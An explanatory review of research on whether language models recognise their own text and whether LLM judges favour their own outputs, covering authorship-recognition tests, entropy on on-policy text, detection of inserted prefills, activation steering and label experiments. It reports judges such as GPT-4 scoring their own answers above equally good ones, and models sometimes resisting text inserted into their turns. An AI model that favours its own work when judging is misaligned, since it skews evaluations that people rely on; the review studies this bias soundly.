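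With code, models seem to rely on an even simpler cue, which is length. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had models pick their own solution to a programming task from a pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, where its own solution was longer in 89% of pairs, and 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, where its own was longer in 33%. Across 14 such pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the evaluator's solution was longer.

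Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out comments and type annotations and standardised the variable names. Ten of twelve retested results became indistinguishable from chance, yet a trained classifier could still attribute most of the pairs, so the code still contained evidence of its author that the models did not use. Small mistakes in a prompt can also make models appear to succeed. In an early version of one task, the prompt listed the two authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

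### Judging a single text

A model shown one text at a time cannot answer by picking the better of two, but it can still lean towards "yes" or "no", which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of 1,000 texts, 100 from each model. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500.

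A model can score below 90% and still recognize its own text. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others. It is right 80% of the time, which is below the 90% it would get by always answering "no", but it distinguishes its own texts from the others well. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on other texts, so chance is always 50%.

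The results from Bai and colleagues are still poor by a fairer measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of its own texts that it recognizes. The imaginary model above would have an F1 of 44%, but none of the ten real models reached 30%. Barkhordar and Thapa did report balanced accuracy for single pieces of code, at 49% to 58% for five models on three benchmarks.

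Bai and colleagues also had the models choose each text's author from a list of all ten models. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, four models often linked good writing with these two families, so the quality heuristic appears here too.

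This task also requires a model to identify itself by name, so a model could recognise its own style perfectly and still pick the wrong name. In one trace, GPT-5 wrote that "gpt-5" could not be a real name because OpenAI had not released it. When asked "Who are you?", GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, identified itself as Claude in half of its answers.

Newer models have done much better at naming authors than the earlier near-chance results. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories. Given one text and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right laboratory for 59%.

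But the same models rarely named the exact model. Even Fable 5.2 did so for only 10.7% of all texts, and for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory, probably because its training data contained few examples of the newest ones. These models also attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. A current model can therefore often recognise the style of its family, but may be unable to distinguish its own text from that of a related model or a close imitator. Desai and colleagues asked who wrote each text but never asked "did you write this?", so they did not measure whether a model would claim authorship.

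### What the assistant learns in post-training

A model can tell its own text from human writing more easily than from another assistant's text. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a model must tell its own continuation of a text from the human original. In a pilot, people scored 100% on this part of the benchmark, which suggests that the two were easy to tell apart. A model could pass such a test by detecting machine-written text in general.

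Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, used both comparisons. When shown pairs of texts, Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model, could tell its own text from human text in all four datasets and from other models' text in three. But its texts were often the longer ones, and it used length as a cue. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to equal length, it could still tell its text from human text but could barely tell it from other assistants' text.

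They also showed the model one text at a time and compared the probability of "yes" after its own text with the probability after the human one. This measure can detect a slight difference even in a model that nearly always answers "no". The assistant succeeded on 57.2%, 61.0%, 52.3% and 65.8% of items in the four datasets, and only the 52.3% result was compatible with chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the assistant became familiar with its own style through post-training. A base model might also fail because nobody has trained it to answer questions or given it anything for "you" to refer to.

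The assistant did not seem to use perplexity to recognize its own texts, although it would have helped. Its texts had substantially lower perplexity than the human ones in all four datasets, and in most cases it would have done better by picking the text with lower perplexity as its own. Yet the correlation between perplexity and its answers was at most 0.16, and usually in the wrong direction.

Ackerman and Panickssery then searched the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer for each token) for the source of its authorship claims. They took 290 pairs of human and model texts for which the model had identified both authors correctly, and subtracted its average activations on the human texts from those on its own. This gave them a direction they could use to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model ran. Steering around layers 14 to 16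 made the model claim every test text as its own, and steering the opposite way made it deny writing any of them, so the direction controlled the model's answers without making them more accurate.

A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Surgery* that three models' activations differed clearly between texts the model had written and other texts, but the models' yes-or-no answers about whether they had written a text averaged only 39% to 49% accuracy.

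Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of four small models as they read news summaries. Given one summary by the model and one by a person, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 98% of the time, even when the model did not see the article. Perplexity worked about as well when the model saw the article. Without the article, perplexity was near chance for three models and usually ranked the pair in the wrong order for the fourth.

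A trained classifier can exploit any consistent difference between two sets of texts, even one that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. So to show that a model processes its own text differently, we need to look at what it does with the text.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey report that the entropy of a model's next-token predictions is, overall, three to four times lower for text the model wrote (on-policy) than for other text (off-policy).

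The strongest evidence is the five-model grid, in which each assistant had its lowest entropy on its own replies to a shared set of 20 prompts. If Llama's replies were simply easier to continue, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on them. The effect must therefore depend on the match between the model that wrote the text and the model reading it.

Part of this match is almost automatic in the assistant turn. A model that reads its own reply after the original prompt computes the same probabilities it sampled the reply from, so if its entropy was low during writing, it will also be low during reading. It is more telling that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also had its lowest entropy on its own replies when they appeared in a user turn or without chat formatting, although the gap was largest in the assistant turn.

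Explicit recognition shows the opposite pattern. St. Amand and colleagues tested both layouts, and their models were typically better at identifying their own text when it was in a user turn.

The entropy gap grew with model size, from close to zero in models of about two billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, according to which the three- to fourfold difference holds across size classes. Each size class contained only two or three models, so differences between model families may account for some of the trend.

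OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, shows when the gap appears:

- The base model had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, its entropy was lower on its own text in the assistant turn. Elsewhere it was higher than on other models' text.
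- After direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, entropy was lower on its own text in all three layouts.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, widened the gap further.

The middle two stages ordinarily use a fixed set of replies rather than ones the model generates during training, so a model evidently doesn't have to train on its own output to process it differently from other text. If OLMo-3 is typical, preference training also extends the effect to the user turn, where it could influence a judge, but a single model is limited evidence for this.

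### How surprise affects the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey suspected that a model becomes more confident when the tokens it reads match its predictions. To test this, they took a fixed context and recorded the model's entropy. They then appended a single token, sometimes the most likely one and sometimes a less likely one, and measured the entropy again. The results roughly followed a straight line:

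ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, and ΔH is the change in entropy after it. S is the surprise of the token, −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, so (S − H)/H measures how far the token's surprise exceeds that average, as a fraction of the average. The slope a is the sensitivity to this excess surprise. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

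Suppose the entropy H is 1 nat, a is 0.4 and the new token had a probability of 0.22, which is a surprise of 1.5 nats. The entropy rises to 1.2 nats if β is zero and falls to 0.9 if β is −0.3. A token with a surprise of 1 nat would leave the entropy unchanged if β is zero and cut it to 0.7 if β is −0.3.

The slope was similar for the base model on web text, the assistant on web text and the assistant at the start of a chat reply. The intercept was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. The formula suggests how a model could treat its own text differently without identifying the author. Another writer's tokens tend to be more surprising than the model predicts, which raises entropy, while the model's own tokens are on average no more surprising than predicted.

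The chat measurements come from only 20 prompts, each at the point where the reply begins. The first word of a reply may determine much of what follows, so the large drop there may not continue. A constant negative β at every token would soon drive the entropy close to zero.

Steering gave more direct evidence that surprise matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged each group. Output entropy fell when they moved the activations towards the low-surprise averages and rose when they moved them towards the high-surprise averages. They also found activations that tracked entropy itself, but steering along those over a range of 0.93 nats changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Surprise therefore has a causal effect on entropy, although the experiment doesn't show how much of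 the gap between the model's own text and other text it explains.

### Detecting an inserted opening

The same model can sometimes report that someone else wrote the beginning of its reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave it open prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model usually chooses a topic before it writes anything. They inserted an opening like "Haggis is" into the assistant turn, let the model finish the reply, and had it judge whether the opening was its own. In the five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the probability of the correct verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

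As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for later use. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the open prompt with those for a prompt that asked about haggis. The inserted opening now matched the apparent request, and the probability of reporting an insertion fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the other. When the model had chosen its own topic and nothing had been inserted, the same swap made it report an insertion. The swap worked in both cases even after the reply was complete, so the model seems to compare the reply with its stored plan only when it has to say whether text was inserted.

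This comparison does not seem to use surprise. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap along the surprise and entropy directions they had found, the verdict did not change. Applying the rest reproduced the full effect. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in newer models, which sometimes notice text inserted into their own turns but may flag it or resist it without doing both.

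Separate pathways could explain why a model's own text is easy for it to predict while perplexity barely predicts its claims of authorship. But the two tests of explicit recognition differ. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that a model may recognise its output by checking it against its earlier intentions. This is possible within one conversation, but a judge given a quoted summary in a new conversation has no stored intentions to check it against and must rely on something else.

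### Recognition under different personas

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) studied that harder case in the same Llama model. With no special role, the model gave "me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 when asked who wrote its own one-sentence summaries, and near zero for human-written ones. But the probability was about as high for summaries written by its base model.

He then had the model write summaries in 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and judge them in each role. The model claimed a summary as its own with an average probability of 0.78 when it judged in the same role it had written in. Its mistakes were not symmetric. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30.

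Entropy predicted the ordinary assistant's claims of authorship well. The more the assistant's entropy on a role's text exceeded the model's entropy on that text when playing the role, the less often the assistant claimed the text, with a correlation of −0.81. For roles far from the assistant, such as the pirate, the better predictor was how much lower the role's entropy was than the assistant's on the same text. The model may be using the assistant as a baseline, but these correlations don't establish the mechanism.

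Low entropy alone does not lead the model to claim that it wrote a text. Its entropy was very low on well-known passages, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but it still denied writing them.

Another experiment in the paper complicates the idea of two separate pathways. Steering along an entropy direction in the early layers moved the probability of "me" from about 0.99 to about 0.05. At both extremes, the probability was the same for the model's own summaries and for human ones, so the model had stopped distinguishing between them. Most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text, and made it claim its own text less often whichever way it was steered. The direction may control how readily the model claims authorship in general more than whether it recognizes a particular text.

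How a model gets from reading a quoted text to saying "I wrote this" therefore remains unknown. Asvin G. and Lindsey also leave open how surprise changes entropy and what else contributes to the gap. They used simple prompts and models well behind the current best, and they did not test agents, whose own output alternates with files and tool results.

They measured entropy rather than perplexity, and no model in their study rated the quality of a text.

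## Does recognising a text as its own make a model prefer it?

To explain self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a judge might give a text a better mark because it recognises the text as its own. This could mean that models which are better at recognising their own text also favour it more, or that a judge favours a particular text because it has recognised that text. They tested the first version and acknowledge that their controls cannot settle the second. The second matters more in practice because it predicts that disguising a text will reduce the bias.

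A judge can also learn who wrote a text by reading a label. It then doesn't need to recognise the author from the text, so if labels affect its judgments, that doesn't show that judges work out who wrote unlabelled texts.

### Training models to recognise their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, which also included human summaries. The summaries were one sentence long for XSUM and three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to another one and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred. Each score is the model's confidence in its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means it favoured neither.

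GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did little better than chance overall. GPT-4 also had the strongest self-preference, scoring 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 scored 0.51 on both.

Panickssery and colleagues had 20 people compare the models' summaries to see whether quality could justify these scores. The participants preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was much stronger. Even if it had always chosen its own CNN/DailyMail summary over the human one, its preference score would still have averaged about 0.87 against the other models.

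This gap is only suggestive. People often disagree about short summaries, which brings a win rate closer to 50%. A consistent judge could therefore pick a slightly better summary far more than 63% of the time without being biased. Panickssery and colleagues also point out that when two models judged each other's summaries, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1, whereas the scores of two unbiased judges with the same standards would add up to exactly 1. The excess shows that each model leaned towards its own summaries, though a difference in taste could also produce it.

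The central experiment trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles from one dataset. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5's recognition score on new XSUM articles rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. On CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.75. Across the trained models, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

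The evidence that recognising a text as its own makes a model prefer it comes mostly from GPT-3.5. The paper reports over 90% recognition accuracy for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but Llama 2's average recognition scores after training ranged from 0.45 to 0.79.

### What else the training changed

Training of any kind might have increased self-preference, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated tasks. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail after training on articles from the same dataset.

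| GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| (no extra training) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| a summary at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These results lie on the same line as the recognition runs, which Panickssery and colleagues count in favour of their hypothesis. However, a model that has learned to pick the longer summary has learned nothing about authorship. It seems to have kept picking the longer one whether the prompt asked which summary it wrote or which it preferred. GPT-3.5's own summaries were presumably the shorter ones here, which would explain the low scores. The prompts for all these tasks are very similar, and each asks for "1" or "2", so a rule learned on one could easily carry over to another. The model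 trained to pick its own summary may likewise have kept picking it when asked which summary it preferred.

Training also made answers more extreme in general. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of XSUM pairs when the order of the summaries changed. After recognition training on XSUM, it did so in 9%. Preferences that depend on order average out near 0.5, so removing this dependence would reveal any existing preference. This can't fully explain the rise in self-preference, because GPT-3.5 also chose its own summary more often among pairs where order didn't change its preference, up from 72% to 94%.

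Even without training, models tended to prefer the individual summaries they were more confident they had written. Panickssery and colleagues measured this link with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-3.5, tau was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. For Llama 2, it was 0.73 and 0.50, although Llama 2 was almost at chance in recognising its own summaries. The quality heuristic would produce this pattern, because a model using it claims whichever text seems better.

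Pombal and colleagues also found that nine open-weight judges, marking against rubrics, showed stronger self-preference on outputs they identified as their own, especially on programming problems, but this too is only a correlation.

Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that training had improved the models' writing and so justified a stronger preference. The judges slightly preferred summaries written before the training. Later, there was no excess preference in the matched-error control for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on either dataset, although GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because its substitutes were newer.

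### Disguising the judge's answer

Panickssery and colleagues suggested a more direct test: reword a text so that the model no longer recognises it, and see whether the preference disappears. Mahbub and Feng (2026) ran this test in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B up to DeepSeek-V3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words and gave a reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers and focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

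In those cases, whether a judge picked an answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with whether it picked that answer as correct. Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. After the change, the judges recognised their own answers less often and more often picked the correct answer over their own.

The edit could have made the judge's answer worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and these judges' preferences changed much less. Human raters also found no difference in quality in 500 examples. A judge's own wording therefore seems to affect that judge in particular.

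The evidence that recognition is responsible is weaker. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges, and the changes in accuracy and recognition were not proportional. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on the cases it had answered wrongly rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, while its overall recognition accuracy fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%. Kimi-K2's accuracy rose by 3.3 points and its recognition accuracy fell by 1.1.

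An experiment with code shows a larger mismatch. Another model rewrote programs by Llama-3.3-70B in a different style without changing what they did. When the alternative was a correct program by GPT-3.5, the rewriting raised Llama's accuracy as a judge from 23% to 55%, but its recognition accuracy stayed at about 14%. The percentages imply only about 22 cases, so this is weak evidence on its own. Still, Llama rarely identified its own programs even before they were rewritten, so the rewriting could not have reduced its explicit recognition by much.

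Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because detectors of machine-written text use a related effect, in which changing a few words raises a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models. Swapping in synonyms may therefore have made the answer less familiar to the judge as well as harder to recognise, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### When the preference comes back

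If differences in style cause the bias, giving both answers the same style should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would look like the judge's own. Instead, this increased both the judges' recognition of their own answers and their preference for their own wrong answers.

They conclude that when style doesn't affect the choice, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. On this view, self-preference cannot be removed completely, because the judge would have to stop relying on its beliefs about what is correct.

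However, the preference that returned after the paraphrase may have been for any answer the judge agreed with, which isn't self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three of these judges on the same reading task, and only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

Agreement also doesn't explain why the preference was stronger after the paraphrase than before it. The judge already agreed with its own answer before the paraphrase, and the answer's style could only have strengthened the preference. Perhaps a judge weakens an argument when it paraphrases a conclusion it believes is wrong. The human check that Mahbub and Feng describe covered only the synonym edits, so it can't rule this out.

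Mahbub and Feng also tried to test style against belief by pairing the judge's wrong option with a reason written by its competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when their own reasoning supported it, while the two smaller ones more often kept their original choice when a competitor argued for it. Mahbub and Feng attribute the larger judges' result to stronger self-recognition. But larger models probably also write better arguments, so all five judges may have followed the more persuasive reason.

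### Judging selections instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having models select sentences from a fixed pool without writing a story from them. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it judged most useful for a story, and repeated this 30 times.

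The selections still carried information about which model made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the others identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

In the first experiment, all ten models rated all 300 selections without labels, scoring them from 1 to 7 on four criteria such as originality and coherence. Seven models rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections, but the significant differences were in both directions. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 lower. The quality of the selections explains at least part of these differences, since nearly every judge rated Kimi's highly.

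Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression like the one Spiliopoulou and colleagues used, but estimated the quality of each model's selections from the judges' own ratings instead of human scores. With all ten judges, the coefficient for a judge's own selections was +0.18 points, which looked like significant self-preference. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. Without these two judges, the coefficient was 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

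A judge that barely distinguishes between selections can appear to favour its own when it doesn't. Suppose it gives every selection a 6, while the other judges rate its selections one point below everyone else's. The regression then predicts that it will score its own selections one point lower too, and attributes the difference to self-preference.

Because dropping judges can also bias a result, Chae and colleagues ran a second analysis that kept all ten and allowed each its own degree of self-preference. The average was still +0.18, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to +0.44, which includes both zero and a sizeable bias. The judges differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some could be biased even if the average is near zero.

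Nobody asked the judges whether they recognised their own selections. Chae and colleagues suggest that the signature was too weak for a judge to detect, which would fit the recognition hypothesis. But the preference could also have disappeared because it depends on wording, which this task held constant.

Recent judges show self-preference when they read ordinary unlabelled text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight judges showed this preference. The comparison holds answer quality constant, but a judge may also have ranked its own answer highly because it agreed with the medical advice in it.

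Not every experiment has found a clear self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The models shared a preference for model-written text, but their extra preference for their own text was only 1.9 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

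### Telling the judge who wrote it

Panickssery and colleagues also labelled summaries with their sources, sometimes swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so with swapped labels it preferred the summary that carried its name. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 still preferred its own summary, at 0.89, when the label attributed it to another source. Swapping the labels made almost no difference to Llama 2's scores on either dataset.

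GPT-4 might prefer a summary labelled "GPT-4's summary" partly because GPT-4 has a good reputation, as any other judge might. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and others in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, which made Gemini appear biased against itself.

Their second experiment used no names. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly equally when they were unlabelled. The judge then rated each selection separately, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

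The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the first label and 4.50 with the second. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48. The first label therefore raised scores by about 0.43 points relative to the second, and the true source made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about self-preference without labels, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs that the judge already rated equally.

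The next table sets the first experiment's raw differences beside the average change each label produced, relative to the same judge's unlabelled scores.

| Judge | Own minus others, unlabelled | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
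| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored selections higher with the first label than with the second. For six of them, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap, even though it scored its own selections well below others' when they were unlabelled. How a judge responds to being told that a selection is its own evidently doesn't predict how it scores its own unlabelled selections.

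The difference in scores between the two labels is more reliable than the direction of each label's change from the unlabelled prompt. Only the labelled prompts included the information that the selection had been made for writing a story, which could have shifted all their scores. The second label also reveals that a language model made the selection, and some judges mark down work for that reason alone.

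Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label therefore affects scores beyond ordinary writing tasks, though not always in the text's favour.

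### Names have weaker effects

Studies that identify the author by name find smaller and less consistent effects. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. *Agents-as-Peers*, a 2026 study of models assessing each other's answers, found that revealing names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". On four texts that Popov had written himself, seeing its own family name rather than a rival's changed a judge's average score by −0.04, −0.10 and +0.05 on a ten-point scale. The effect was much larger on some individual texts. Sonnet scored an economics answer 0.75 points higher under its own label than under its rivals' labels, and a book extract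 0.56 points lower.

Popov then had the three models write 90 texts, so that the effect of a label could be compared with unlabelled preference. With a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than the judge's general leniency and the writer's quality would predict. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 higher, and Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 lower. Adding the judge's own family name instead of a rival's raised the scores of these texts by only 0.02 for Sol and 0.16 for Argon, so most of the bias in those two models was present without a label. The name had no clear effect for Sonnet.

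A name may have less effect than "your own" because the judge has to recognise the name as its own, and models are often wrong about which model they are. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. In its word-association tests, models tended to favour the name of whichever model they currently took themselves to be.

The label experiments show that attribution alone can change a judge's scores, at least when the prompt states it plainly. They don't show that recognition causes the preference found in unlabelled text. The synonym experiment is the best evidence so far that it does, but it changed both how recognisable and how predictable the judge's answer was. A decisive test would have to change recognition without changing the answer's predictability or the judge's agreement with it, and none of these studies did that.

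## Do judges favour their own text because it is easy to predict?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, just because the text is easy for it to predict. According to this familiarity hypothesis, a judge gives better marks to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Its own text usually has low perplexity and so gains the most.

The hypothesis would explain how a judge can favour its own text while being poor at identifying it. Perplexity had little to do with the small Llama assistant's claims of authorship, but it could still affect a judge's marks. The hypothesis can also be tested, because it implies that a judge should have no preference between its own answer and another model's when the two are equally good and equally easy for the judge to predict.

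### Early evidence from human-rated texts

Two studies from 2024 looked for a preference for predictable text in judges that were grading the work of older systems, so that self-preference could not interfere. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score sentences from two tasks, putting structured data into English and correcting grammar. People had already scored the same sentences. The measure of bias is:

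likelihood bias = rank correlation between (log-probability of the text) and (judge's score − human score)

A positive value means that the judge overrates likely text compared with the human raters. GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 on the data task and 0.43 on grammar, and Llama 2 scored 0.17 and 0.21. On the data task, both models were more biased when rating relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) than fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense because likely sentences are often fluent, so a judge that rewards likelihood makes fewer mistakes about fluency.

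Ohi and colleagues could not get GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they used Llama 2's instead. The larger of the two biases, GPT-3.5's, is therefore a preference for text to which Llama 2 assigns a high probability. Their formula also uses the log-probability of the whole text rather than the average per token. This makes long texts count as less likely, so some of the correlation may come from length.

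*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The summaries came from 16 older systems and covered 100 articles. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries that received each rating.

| Mark | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Relevance, GPT-4 | Relevance, experts |
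|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 5.51 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave higher scores to more predictable summaries, but the trend was much steeper for GPT-4. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts, its 5s would go to a more select group of summaries, which could explain why that group had lower perplexity. It would not explain why the summaries GPT-4 gave a 2 had higher perplexity than those the experts gave a 2.

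GPT-4's marks also varied with the perplexity of the article behind the summary. Summaries it gave a 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, and those it gave a 2 came from articles averaging 8.32. For summaries the experts gave a 5 and a 2, the averages were 7.63 and 7.67. If more predictable articles led to better summaries, the experts' marks should have varied in the same way. These perplexities came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so they only approximate how predictable the articles were to GPT-4.

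Neither study measured self-preference. Ohi and colleagues suggested that likelihood might explain it, and left the question to later work.

### How often GPT-4 voted for itself

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) examined that question in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The dataset contains 33,000 of these conversations. Eight of the models in it, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B, judged the same pairs of answers.

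The measure comes from research on fairness in classifiers, where "equal opportunity" means that a classifier is equally good at finding deserving cases in two groups. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voter preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voter preferred that one)

Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4, as judge, agreed with them in 1,852 (0.945). They preferred the other answer in 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (0.425). The difference, 0.520, is the highest score among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B came next, most of the others were close to zero, and three small open models had negative scores.

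The 0.425 means that GPT-4 chose its own answer in 160 of the 278 comparisons it should have lost, or about 58%. The expected rate from choosing at random is 50%. Without a matched-error control, we can't tell how much of the 58% is ordinary error.

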